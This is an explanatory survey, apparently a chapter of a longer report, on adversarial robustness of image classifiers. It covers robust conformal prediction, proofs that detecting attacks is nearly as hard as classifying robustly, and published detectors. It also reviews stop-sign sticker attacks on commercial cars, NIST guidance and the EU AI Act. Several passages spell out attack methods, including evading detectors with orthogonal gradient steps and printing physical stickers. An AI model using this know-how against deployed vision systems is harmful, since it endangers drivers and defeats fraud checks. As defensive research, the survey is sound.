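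In experiments with 256 copies and a target coverage of 90%, the corrected method returned all 10 labels for CIFAR-10, all 100 for CIFAR-100 and all 1,000 for ImageNet. Yan and colleagues then replaced the score with its rank among scores from 500 held-out pictures and passed the rank through a steep S-shaped curve, which pushes most values close to 0 or 1. Few values then lie near the threshold, so raising it lets in few extra labels. For perturbations of up to 0.125, the average set shrank to 2.3 labels on CIFAR-10 and, with special training, 18.3 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet it shrank to 59 for perturbations of up to 0.25, with a tighter inequality in place of Hoeffding's. Using 4,096 copies reduced the CIFAR-10 average to 1.8.

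### Fewer runs for each input

The steep curve almost turns each score into a yes-or-no answer, and Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's method, BinCP, does so completely. It counts the noisy copies on which a label's probability reaches a threshold, and includes the label in the set if the count is high enough. If calibration on clean pictures requires 60% of the copies, BinCP allows for an attack of length r by lowering the requirement to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.6) − r/σ), which is 40% for r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5. This single binary certificate serves every input, whereas earlier methods needed at least one for each calibration or test picture. Yes-or-no answers also allow tighter error bounds than averages do. About 150 copies are enough on CIFAR-10. The best earlier method assumed around 10,000 and returned much larger sets with fewer than 2,000.

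Verifiers can also bound the scores directly, in one run and without noise. Linus Jeary and colleagues did this in 2024, but their method needs access to the model's weights, and they tested it at a radius of only 0.02. At that radius, BinCP's sets were half as large.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, reduced the number of noisy copies to one. Their method, RCP1, adds noise once to each calibration picture and once to the new picture, then runs standard conformal prediction. An attack of length r can lower average coverage from c to Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) − r/σ) at worst, so the method calibrates for higher coverage than the target. With σ = 0.5, it calibrates for 96.3% to keep 90% under attacks of length up to 0.25. The calculation is the same as for the raised threshold, but applied to coverage instead of the score.

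| Method | Runs per input | Average set size at 90% coverage | Guarantee under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 256 | 2.3 of 10 labels on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.125 | Every perturbation |
| Verifier-based sets | 1, with access to the weights | Twice BinCP's at radius 0.02 | Every perturbation |
| BinCP | About 150 | Similar to RCP1's with roughly 64 to 128 runs | Every perturbation |
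| RCP1 | 1 | 2.6 of 10 labels on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12 | On average over the noise |

RCP1 saves the most time on large models. For 5,000 ImageNet images and a pipeline with a diffusion denoiser and a transformer, it took under three minutes, while BinCP with 128 copies took almost six hours. But RCP1's sets grow quickly with the radius. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, they averaged 3.7 labels at a radius of 0.25, 5.3 at 0.5 and all ten at 0.75. At 0.75, the method would have to calibrate for 99.7% coverage, which is impossible with about 200 calibration images. On ImageNet with a ResNet, the average set had 18 labels even at a radius of 0.12, and only 12% of sets had a single label.

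RCP1 also applies the idea to street scenes, where the system marks pixels that might show a car and is allowed to miss 15% of the car pixels on average. Cars filled 5.4% of the image area. The ordinary mask covered 8.3%, and a mask that allows for attacks of up to 0.06 covered 11.0%. Pedestrians filled 1.6%, but the robust mask for them covered 25%, so a vehicle that braked for every marked region would stop far too often.

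Other researchers have tried to preserve coverage without smoothing. In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) also attack the calibration pictures. They found that a suitable calibration attack kept coverage close to the target over a range of test attacks, and that adversarial training made the sets smaller. The result depends on how the test attack compares with the calibration attack, so it is weaker than a bound that holds for every perturbation. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) computes the score from features of network traffic that an attacker's changes do not affect. Coverage is then preserved exactly, provided the attacker cannot alter the chosen features. Photographs have no such features if the attacker can change every pixel.

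### Guarantees that hold only on average

BinCP guarantees that if the prediction set for a clean picture contains the true label, so does the set for every permitted alteration of that picture, apart from a small allowance for sampling error. The chosen 90% coverage is still an average over pictures, but an attacker cannot lower it by searching harder for a damaging alteration.

RCP1's guarantee is weaker because its 90% coverage is also an average over the noise, which the method must draw after the attacker has chosen the perturbation. If the noise is fixed, the attacker can design a perturbation for it and break the guarantee. Submitting the same picture repeatedly could also help the attacker, as it does against diffusion purification, because some draws will produce sets without the true label. The RCP1 paper reports that its sets vary considerably more from draw to draw than BinCP's,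 so two runs on one scan could give a doctor different lists of diagnoses.

An earlier proposal, by Subhankar Ghosh and colleagues in 2023, averages over perturbations, so coverage holds for a typical perturbation within the budget. This helps against random disturbances but not against an attacker, who picks the worst perturbation.

The 2026 paper *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* applies the same trade to certificates, with a method called ProxC. In its simplest form, ProxC adds noise once to the picture it receives and approves the network's answer if the network's confidence in it is above a threshold λ. Attackers have often defeated confidence rules of this kind, but this one has a proven error rate. With the usual setting, an attacker who stays within the budget can change the answer and still have it approved for at most 5% of inputs, on average.

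The proof works because the defender uses the slow certificate, full randomized smoothing, to set λ. The researchers run it once on a few hundred clean, unlabelled pictures. No attack within the budget can change the answer for a certified picture, so only uncertified pictures can lead to false approvals. The researchers choose the lowest λ at which noisy copies of the uncertified pictures rarely pass. Because an attacker can raise the chance of approval, a tolerance of 5% has to shrink to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ). With σ = 0.5, that is 2.7% for a radius of 0.14, 0.4% for 0.5 and 0.08% for 0.75. Establishing a rate of 0.08% would take more than a thousand calibration pictures. The study used at most 500, and the basic method has no result at that radius.

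At a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, ProxC approved 56.1% of pictures, and the full certificate approved 70.1%. ProxC both approved and correctly labelled 48.5%, compared with 56.1% for the full certificate. ProxC needed 51 runs per picture, 50 of them to choose the label, while the full certificate needed 2,000. A second version, which sends rejected pictures to the full certificate, approved 72.4% but averaged 829 runs per picture. At a radius of 0.5, the basic version approved 29.0%, about half as many as the full certificate.

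The 5% is a share of all inputs, so when the system approves 56% of them, an attacker could have changed up to 9% of the approved answers. The rate can also be higher for some classes, especially rare ones. The guarantee assumes that the clean inputs follow the same distribution as the calibration pictures. An attacker who can also choose which pictures to submit could concentrate on the classes where approvals are least reliable. The researchers suggest uses where a bounded error rate is tolerable, such as auditing large datasets and deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

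## Why detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them, from 2021

A detector only has to flag that a picture has been altered, while a robust classifier has to identify what the picture showed before the attack. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that, with unlimited computing time, a detector can withstand perturbations only twice as large as a classifier can. Readers can also use the proof to check a detector's published results before anyone attacks it.

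### From a detector to a classifier

The theorem concerns a system that either labels an input or rejects it. Such a system is robust on a picture x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε of x.

Anyone who has such a detector can build a classifier from it that never rejects:

1. Run the detector on the received picture x̂. If it gives a label, output that label.
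2. If it rejects x̂, search all pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that picture.
3. If there is no such picture, guess.

This classifier is correct whenever the detector is robust on x and the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is correct because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search must find a picture the detector accepts, because x itself is accepted and is within ε/2 of x̂. Even if the search finds another picture x′ first, x′ is within ε/2 of x̂, which is within ε/2 of x, so x′ is within ε of x, where every label the detector gives is correct.

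Suppose each picture is a single number, with cats at 0 and dogs at 9, and the detector accepts only values within 0.5 of either. An attacker with a budget of 8 can move a cat as far as 8, just short of 8.5, where the detector starts accepting values as dogs. If the new classifier receives a 4, the detector rejects it, so the classifier searches from 0 to 8. The only accepted values in that range are labelled "cat", so it answers "cat". This is correct for any attacker with a budget of 4, since a dog could not have moved below 5.

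The same argument is standard for error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because turning one valid message into the other takes three flips, but can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message.

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. The detector runs the classifier on an input x̂, searches within ε/2 of x̂ for a picture with a different label, and rejects x̂ if it finds one. Suppose an attacker changes a picture x by up to ε to produce x̂, and the detector accepts it. Then every picture within ε/2 of x̂ has the same label as x̂, including the midpoint between x and x̂. The midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, so the robust classifier labels it correctly, which means the label of x̂ is correct too.

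The first construction preserves accuracy on ordinary pictures, but the second can greatly reduce it. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a low-compute form of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 achieved robust accuracy of 42.4% at 8/255 and 62.1% at 4/255 under AutoAttack. With a perfect search, the second construction would turn the 4/255 result into a detector with 62.1% robust accuracy at 8/255, a gain of almost 20 points. However, the detector would also reject every ordinary picture within 4/255 of an input that the classifier labels differently, reducing clean accuracy from 85.7% for the classifier alone to 62.1%.

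### Published claims that imply too much

Tramèr compares two imaginary claims about CIFAR-10 defences. The first is that a classifier has 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, and the second is that a classifier that can reject inputs has 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. Experts would have doubted the first claim at once, because in 2021 the best classifier trained without extra data scored about 79% at 4/255. By the theorem, the second claim implies the first, even though it might have seemed plausible.

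*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) notes that most papers test only one budget, typically 8/255, so updating this comparison for 2026 requires an estimate. The record network of Bartoldson and colleagues scores 93.7% on clean images and 73.7% at 8/255, and interpolating linearly gives about 84% at 4/255. The real figure is probably slightly higher, because accuracy tends to fall faster as the budget grows. For example, the classifier in Tramèr's comparison scored 85% at 2/255, 79% at 4/255, 59% at 10/255 and 44% at 13/255. Detection at 90% for 8/255 would therefore still imply a new record at 4/255, but by perhaps five points instead of eleven.

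Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he subtracted the detector's missed attacks, its false alarms and the classifier's ordinary errors from 100%. One CIFAR-10 detector from 2021 missed up to 19% of attacks and raised false alarms on up to 20% of clean images, and its classifier got 5% wrong. These figures imply robust accuracy of at least 56% at an L2 budget of 4. The best classifier he knew of scored 10% at half that budget. On MNIST, the same detector's budget was larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could have swapped one for the other.

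Twelve of the 14 detectors implied classifiers better than any that existed. Four of the 14 had been tested on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget, in papers by Ma and Liu, by Lee and colleagues, by Li and colleagues, and in *The Odds are Odd*. They can also be compared with the current record without any estimate, because a network's robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows:

| Detector | Claim with rejection | Implied classifier | Best in Tramèr's comparison | Record network now |
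|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Liu, 2019 | 96% at 4/255 | 96% at 2/255 | 85% | At most 93.7% |
| *The Odds are Odd*, 2019 | 66% at 8/255 | 66% at 4/255 | 79% | At least 73.7% |
| Lee and colleagues, 2018 | 81% at 20/255 | 81% at 10/255 | 59% | At most 73.7% |
| Li and colleagues, 2019 | 80% at 26/255 | 80% at 13/255 | 44% | At most 73.7% |

The detection claims that seemed too good to be true in 2021 still seem so. Ma and Liu's claim even implies a classifier that is more accurate under attack than the record-holding network is on clean images.

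Attacks have confirmed many of these suspicions. Carlini and Wagner had defeated three of the 14 detectors in 2017, including Feinman's density and dropout scores, and He and colleagues had defeated feature squeezing. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, attacked two more on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.03, about 8/255. They set each detector to reject 1% of the ordinary pictures that its classifier got right. On the attacked pictures that each detector accepted, the error rate was 94.1% for Lee's and 99.0% for the other. Tramèr attributes the inflated claims to weak testing, since most of the designers had tried only fixed attacks.

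Passing the test is little evidence that a detector works. The detector in *The Odds are Odd* was one of the two whose claims did not exceed what the best classifiers achieve, but adaptive attacks had already reduced its detection rate to zero.

### Four more detectors and a better attack

An attack on a classifier with a detector must make a picture get the wrong label and also look ordinary to the detector. Attackers had usually combined these goals into one sum, the classifier's loss plus λ times the detector's score. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) explained why this often fails. The search may use up its budget making a picture look more ordinary to a detector that already accepts it, while the classifier still gives the right label.

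Their simpler attack pursues one goal at a time. At each step, it follows the classifier's gradient if the classifier does not yet give the target label, and the detector's gradient if it does. But the two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, so each step can undo the last. A second version therefore removes the part of each step that would affect the other goal. If a is the step that would best fool the classifier and b is the detector's gradient, the attack moves along

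a − (a·b / ‖b‖²) b

which is at right angles to b. With a = (3, 4) and b = (−1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The attack gives up the first part of the step, which would have changed the detector's score, and keeps the second.

Bryniarski and colleagues used these attacks on four previously unbroken detectors. The next table shows the success rates at a budget of 0.01, about 2.6/255, with the detectors set to raise false alarms on 5% of ordinary pictures. Each attack had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label.

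| Detector | Warning sign it looks for | Success rate reported earlier | Success rate of the better new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Patterns planted in training to lure attacks | 2% | 100% |
| Dense layer analysis | Unusual activity in the inner layers | At most 13% | 83% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | Disagreement with a second network that transforms the picture first | At most 9% | 93% |
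| Steganalysis (ImageNet) | Unusual differences between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% |

At 0.031, or about 8/255, all four rates were 100%. The designers of the first two detectors confirmed that the new examples evaded them. The steganalysis result is slightly weaker evidence, because the researchers rebuilt that detector with a simpler final stage to compute gradients. The third detector is the closest to an uncertainty estimate, since it relies on disagreement between two networks.

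One response is to train the detector against such attacks. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) does this, with attacker and defender competing as they do in adversarial training. It considers several attacks, including the orthogonal attack. Tramèr's theorem also applies to a detector trained this way, so very high robust accuracy would again imply an unusually good classifier.

### Does it matter that nobody can run the classifier?

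The classifier in Tramèr's proof has to search every picture within ε/2 of its input, and no known method can do this reliably for a deep network in a practical time. The theorem therefore rules out only a detector that is better than every classifier, including those too slow to use. It still allows for a detector that works far better than any practical classifier.

Tramèr replies that a slow classifier that robust would still be a surprise, because nobody knows how to gain robustness from computing power alone. He cites a proof by Schmidt and colleagues that, on one artificial task, a robust classifier needs more training examples than an ordinary one, however much computation is available. He also notes that adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training pictures, but the networks fail on new pictures, which suggests that they lack data. His construction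 needs no data beyond the detector's training data, so if a claim of very strong detection were true, a search could make up for the missing data.

Later scaling results only partly support this reply. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the previous record network had been too large for its data, which fits Tramèr's view. But their own record took more computation as well as more pictures, and the extra pictures came from image generators. Computing power had in effect produced the data, so the two are harder to separate than Tramèr assumed. However, those results concern computation during training, so they do not show that the kind of search his classifier runs on each input after training helps.

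Certified defences provide some independent support, because weak attacks cannot inflate their figures. One certified classifier has 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a certified detector has 37% at 8/255. With both budgets doubled, the figures are 33% and 32%. Tramèr cautions that this comparison means less than it seems to, since unlimited computation would obviously help to certify a network. Still, detection has so far handled perturbations about twice as large as classification has at similar accuracy, as the theorem predicts.

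I would be wrong to extend the test to every kind of attack, however.

The proof adds two distances together, but the size of a sticker does not behave like a distance. Two changes that each fit inside one small sticker can together alter two separate parts of the picture, which no single small sticker could do.

### What rejection can still buy

Adversarial training demands a confident right answer everywhere within the budget and sets no rule beyond it. Stutz and colleagues' method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training, teaches the network to lose confidence as a picture moves away from the original. During training, the attack looks for the perturbation δ that gives some wrong class the highest confidence. The network then learns the target

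λ · (true label) + (1 − λ) · (equal probability for every class), with λ = (1 − ‖δ‖∞/ε)¹⁰

With ten classes, a perturbation that uses a tenth of the budget gives λ = 0.35 and a target of 41% for the true class. At half the budget, λ is 0.001 and the target is almost exactly 10% for every class. Half of each training batch is clean pictures with their ordinary labels. In use, the system rejects any input on which its confidence is below a threshold.

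Stutz and colleagues hoped that the low confidence would extend to attacks that the network had never met. They compared it with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, giving both networks a threshold that rejected 1% of correctly classified clean pictures. The figures are error rates on attacked pictures that passed the threshold:

| Attack | Adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated |
|---|---|---|
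| L∞, 0.03 (used in training) | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| L∞, 0.06 | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| L2, 2 | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| A few pixels, changed by any amount | 74.4% | 23.0% |

Clean error also fell, from 16.6% to 10.1% before any rejection. The method gave no advantage against the attack used in training, but a large one against some attacks not used in training.

On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the most successful single run of an attack on Stutz and colleagues' network produced an error rate of 23.6%, while taking the most damaging result for each picture over 84 runs gave 39.1%. For adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues took their network's wider gap to mean that it was harder to attack. The gap also suggests that individual attack runs often got stuck, and that better attacks might raise the error rate further.

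Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, designed stronger attacks that eliminated the method's advantage on SVHN. They also found that tiny changes could make it reject a picture. For 99.3% of MNIST test digits, some change of at most 0.02 was enough. Most earlier measures count any rejection of an altered input as correct, including these. But if a car rejects a speed-limit sign, a person may need to take over.

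Chen and colleagues therefore make the cost of a rejection depend on the size of the perturbation. Rejecting a clean or barely altered picture costs as much as a wrong answer, and rejecting a heavily altered one costs little or nothing. Their detector rejects any input that lies within a chosen distance of the classifier's decision boundary. For protection against wrong answers up to 8/255, the designer has these choices, among others:

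| Rejects inputs this close to the boundary | Robustness the classifier needs | Still answers correctly up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| 2/255 | 6/255 | 4/255 |
| 4/255 | 4/255 | 0 |

The last row is Tramèr's converse, where the system may reject any altered input, however small the change. In the middle row, some of the factor of two is given up so that small disturbances do not stop the system.

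In practice, the defender runs ten steps of PGD on each received picture and rejects it if the label changes. On CIFAR-10 the search radius was 0.0055, about 1.4/255, which rejected roughly 5% of the clean pictures that the classifier got right. Chen and colleagues attacked this system with full knowledge of it. Some attacks tried to force rejections, and others looked for wrong labels that would survive the defender's own search. The figures are the share of test pictures on which the attacker succeeded:

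| System | 8/255, only rejecting clean pictures counts as an error | 8/255, rejecting changes up to 0.8/255 also counts | 16/255, only rejecting clean pictures counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with a confidence threshold | 50.0% | 50.1% | 89.5% |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 72.3% | 100% | 91.2% |
| Adversarial training with the boundary check | 43.3% | 43.3% | 82.9% |
| TRADES with the boundary check | 42.9% | 42.9% | 78.1% |

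The boundary check helps by about seven points at 8/255 and almost never rejects pictures because of tiny changes. It helps far more on MNIST, where a network trained for a budget of 0.3 failed on every digit at 0.4 when it relied on a confidence threshold, but on only 9.6% when it rejected inputs within 0.1 of the boundary. The theory predicts this, since 0.3 and 0.1 add up to 0.4. The CIFAR-10 networks were much less robust, so rejection had less robustness to extend. Even with the check, the attacker succeeded on 43% of pictures at 8/255, whereas the record network, which never rejects anything, fails on 26%. A deployer would gain more from a better classifier than from adding this check to an older one.

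### Detectors of 2025 and 2026

Researchers continue to propose detectors based on uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues use USAD to test whole batches of images. *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) combines several warning signs in a detector for cameras and other vision sensors. *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues, 2025) applies Monte Carlo dropout to images of landmines and unexploded ordnance.

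| Detector | Main claim | What the attacker used | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Detects every attacked batch of ten at 4/255 | The classifier and the test | Yes, by the designers; detection fell to 82% |
| Boughdiri and colleagues | Area under the curve of 92.1% across five kinds of attack | The classifier only | None reported |
| Lekhak and colleagues | Uncertainty rises when a picture is attacked | The classifier only | None reported |

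USAD's results do not conflict with Tramèr's theorem, because the theorem applies to systems that must stop every wrong answer, and a batch test can miss a single attacked picture among many ordinary ones. Zhou's results also show a trade-off between the test's two parts. With ten attacked pictures in a batch of fifty, the part that measures spread raised an alarm 78% of the time on its own, compared with 35% for the combined test. But an adaptive attacker can suppress spread more easily than the other part. The adaptive attacks were tested only on batches in which every picture was attacked, so the results do not show how well USAD would detect adaptive attacks mixed with ordinary pictures.

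AEGIS makes ten copies of each picture and randomly alters them, for example by flipping or blurring. It then computes five numbers, including the average entropy and how often the label changes. An evidential network turns these into Dirichlet counts for six categories, one for clean pictures and five for kinds of attack. Average entropy was 0.23 on clean pictures and between 1.12 and 1.45 on attacked ones.

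Boughdiri and colleagues describe their attacker as white-box, but in their experiments the attacker used that access only to fool the classifier. Their "zero-day" test used an attack new to the detector, PGD combined with rotation and scaling. The area under the curve fell to 86.5%, even though the attack was not designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knew the system could average gradients over the random alterations and search for a picture whose five numbers match those of an ordinary one. Similar attacks defeated *The Odds are Odd*, which also relied on attacked pictures being unstable. Tramèr's check is inconclusive here, because an area under the curve does not translate into a robust accuracy and some of the attacks are patches.

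The landmine study is a proof of concept on a simulated dataset of grenades, landmines, projectiles and rockets. Its evidence on attacks comes from one picture. The uncertainty score was 0.222 before the attack, and PGD raised it to 2.454 at a budget of 0.02 and 5.614 at 0.03. The one-step attack raised it only to between 0.278 and 0.555. One noisy picture that the network classified correctly scored 0.839, so a threshold low enough to catch the one-step attacks would have rejected that picture too. Lekhak and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work against every attack.

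The large values under PGD may not reflect doubt. They exceed 1, which a variance of probabilities cannot do, so the score presumably measures the variance of the logits. The network applies dropout only just before its last layer, so this variance grows with the square of the values entering that layer. An attack that increases those values can therefore raise the score even when all 100 dropout passes agree on the same wrong class. To keep the score low, an adaptive attacker would look for a wrong answer with moderate logits. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 attack on dropout would be a natural starting point.

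## From benchmarks to deployed systems, standards and law

Nearly every attacker described so far could edit the image file directly. Someone attacking a car's vision system usually can't, and has to change the scene in front of the camera instead. The change must work from different distances and angles and in different light, and it must use colours that a printer can produce.

### Stickers on stop signs

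Researchers at first disagreed about whether physical attacks were practical. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues demonstrated the first one in 2016. Lu and colleagues then found that such attacks rarely worked under realistic changes of view, but other groups soon designed attacks that did. *Adversarial camera stickers*, a 2019 paper that summarises this dispute, proposes putting a sticker with faint dots over the camera's lens.

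The best known of these comes from Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They photographed real signs from many positions, added artificial changes in brightness and angle, and looked for one perturbation δ that worked across all the pictures:

minimise λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS(δ) + E[ L(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), t) ]

The xᵢ are the pictures, and t is the wrong class the attacker wants. M is a mask that confines the change to chosen parts of the sign, and Tᵢ turns and scales the perturbation to match the sign in each picture. NPS penalises colours that the printer cannot reproduce. The average over pictures works like expectation over transformation, except that it averages over camera positions instead of a defence's random numbers. To place the mask, the researchers first ran the attack on the whole sign, favouring changes to few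 pixels, which revealed the most vulnerable areas. They then shaped the stickers to look like graffiti.

They attacked two networks of their own, one trained on US signs and one mainly on German signs, to make them classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The table gives the share of pictures on which the networks made that specific error.

| Attack | Network | From 15 fixed positions | From a moving car |
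|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers spelling words | US signs | 66.7% | – |
| Black and white rectangles | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white rectangles | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

Eykholt and colleagues also report each network's confidence at each fixed position. A car that ignored every answer below 80% confidence would have ignored all 15 wrong answers that the rectangles caused on the US network, none of which exceeded 79%. On the German network, the same kind of sticker caused 13 wrong answers, and the car would have accepted 11 of them, several at 99% confidence. The attack was not designed to control confidence beyond what was needed to produce the target class.

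The attack was white-box, and the researchers cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled the frame. With less careful cropping, the rate at which the attack produced the chosen wrong class fell to 70% on the US network and 60% on the German one, though the networks still misclassified the signs 90% and 100% of the time, respectively. A real car must also find the sign in the scene. Lu and colleagues reported that object detectors, which both locate and classify objects, correctly recognised the altered signs, but Eykholt's group later extended its attack to one such detector.

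### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes what its authors call the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. They printed altered speed limit signs without access to the car's model and report that the signs consistently fooled the system in real driving conditions.

A larger test gave a more mixed result. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide signs from four recent car models sold by leading brands in the United States. They reproduced three published sticker attacks, generated each one against two public models, and put the stickers on stop signs and 25 mph signs. Not every car recognises both signs, so this gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and model. They tested each combination by driving past the sign three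 times.

The car recognised the sign every time in 28 of the 30 combinations, and the attack succeeded every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for transfer between academic models. Both successes were against the stop sign function of the same car. Transfer rates between academic models were a poor guide to which product would fail. One of the successes used Eykholt's attack, which had transferred only 18.9% of the time in earlier tests, while the attack with the highest earlier rate, 89.8%, failed on every car.

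Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is part of the explanation. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted to the sign. A car with this kind of memory needs to recognise a sign only once as it approaches, so a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car might recognise the sign.

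Suppose the car has ten independent chances to recognise a stop sign, and stickers hide the sign 90% of the time. Because the car remembers a sign once it has recognised it, the stickers must work all ten times, which happens only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the time. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there. If a fake sign works 10% of the time, the car will accept it at least once in ten chances 65% of the time. Successive camera frames resemble each other, so the chances are not fully independent and the real effect is probably smaller. When Wang and colleagues allowed for memory in their calculations, some hiding attacks with published success rates of about 50% to 90% succeeded 6.6% of the time or less, even with white-box access.

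Memory does not explain the results on the four cars, though. The one car that did not remember signs resisted every attack, and the car that failed did remember them. Other differences between the products must matter too.

The tests also don't show that the other cars are secure. Three failures in a row are statistically compatible with a true success rate as high as 63% for that combination. The tests took place in sunshine at 5 mph and used existing attacks that nobody had adapted to these cars. An attacker who owned the same model could try many stickers in private and use only the one that worked.

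### Do real attackers compute gradients?

A common objection to this field is that real attackers have easier methods. The best evidence for this is a 2023 paper by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, described in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to attacks and defences from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Apruzzese's group examined a commercial system that looks for fraudulent web pages and passes uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, they found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and there was no sign that they had used an optimisation algorithm.

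In similar incidents, attackers were not bound by the common benchmark limit of changing each pixel by at most 8/255. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. According to US prosecutors, a man in New Jersey later used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

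The phishing study examined a system that uses selective prediction, and it shows that uncertainty can bring some real attacks to a person's attention. But the study included only cases that the system had marked as uncertain, 4,600 in all, which excluded any attack that made the system confidently wrong. It therefore cannot show how many attacks the threshold missed or how sophisticated those were. The evidence is thin in general. Talluri reviewed nine works on testing robustness and found no prospective field study of attacks on systems in use.

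Defenders of worst-case tests reply that attackers can use other means to exploit a fault that testers found with gradients. The car tests support this, because the stickers that hid stop signs were made using gradients of public models, without access to the car's own software. An attacker who can query a system can also attack it without gradients. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and some use only the final label. AI agents that can write attacks also reduce the skill required.

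Both sides are partly right, because failing a worst-case test is more informative than passing one. If a tiny change defeats a model, a less restricted attacker will very probably succeed too. But a model that withstands changes of up to 8/255 per pixel may still fail when someone crops the picture or wears a wig, since robustness to one kind of change often does not extend to others. A deployer should therefore test with simple, realistic attacks as well as gradient attacks.

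### NIST's guidance

NIST's 2025 guide is voluntary. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and by the stage at which they occur. Adversarial examples come under "evasion", meaning attacks on a trained model's inputs.

Vassilev and colleagues judge that adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification, including methods such as bound propagation, have proved resilient. They do not list uncertainty estimates among these defences. All three defences reduce accuracy and require extra computation, and the guide describes building a model that resists evasion while keeping its accuracy as an unsolved problem. Vassilev and colleagues also warn that most mitigations have only experimental support, so an unforeseen attack may defeat them.

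The guide describes detecting adversarial examples as equivalent to classifying them robustly. This is slightly stronger than what Tramèr proved, but either version is a reason to distrust claims that a detector has made the problem easy.

The guide recommends judging accuracy and robustness together. A developer could plot both for every available model and discard any model that another one beats on both. The organisation then has to choose among the rest according to its own priorities. The guide does not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the use.

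NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102, on 9 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks against agentic systems, which act through software tools, and includes a separate index of these attacks. It uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the earlier edition used "AI". The 2025 guide remains the latest final version.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

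Article 15 of the European Union's binding AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their use. Providers must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions.

The Act covers adversarial examples in its paragraph on cybersecurity, among the attacks that providers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and control. Machine-learning researchers would look for them under robustness, but the Act's paragraph on robustness deals mainly with errors, faults and inconsistencies, and mentions backup systems as one remedy. Talluri cites work by Panfili and colleagues that compares the Act's terms with those of machine learning and identifies legal difficulties in turning them into standards.

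Article 15 names adversarial attacks but does not specify a threat model. It sets no perturbation budget, does not state what the attacker knows, and prescribes no measure of robustness. A provider could therefore report a network's accuracy under a small budget, a larger budget or random noise as its robustness, and these figures can differ widely. Doubling the budget cut the accuracy of Amini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network under attack by three quarters, and its accuracy under random noise would be higher than either figure.

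Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. If a system conforms to a harmonised standard, one that the EU requested and then published in its Official Journal, the law presumes that it meets the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026) explains that the standards are late. The European Commission asked for them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one, on quality management, in October 2026. The others, including any on robustness, are still in development.

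The delay is one reason legislators postponed the rules in 2026. The requirements for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The second date would normally apply to a classifier inside a medical device.

### ISO/IEC 24029

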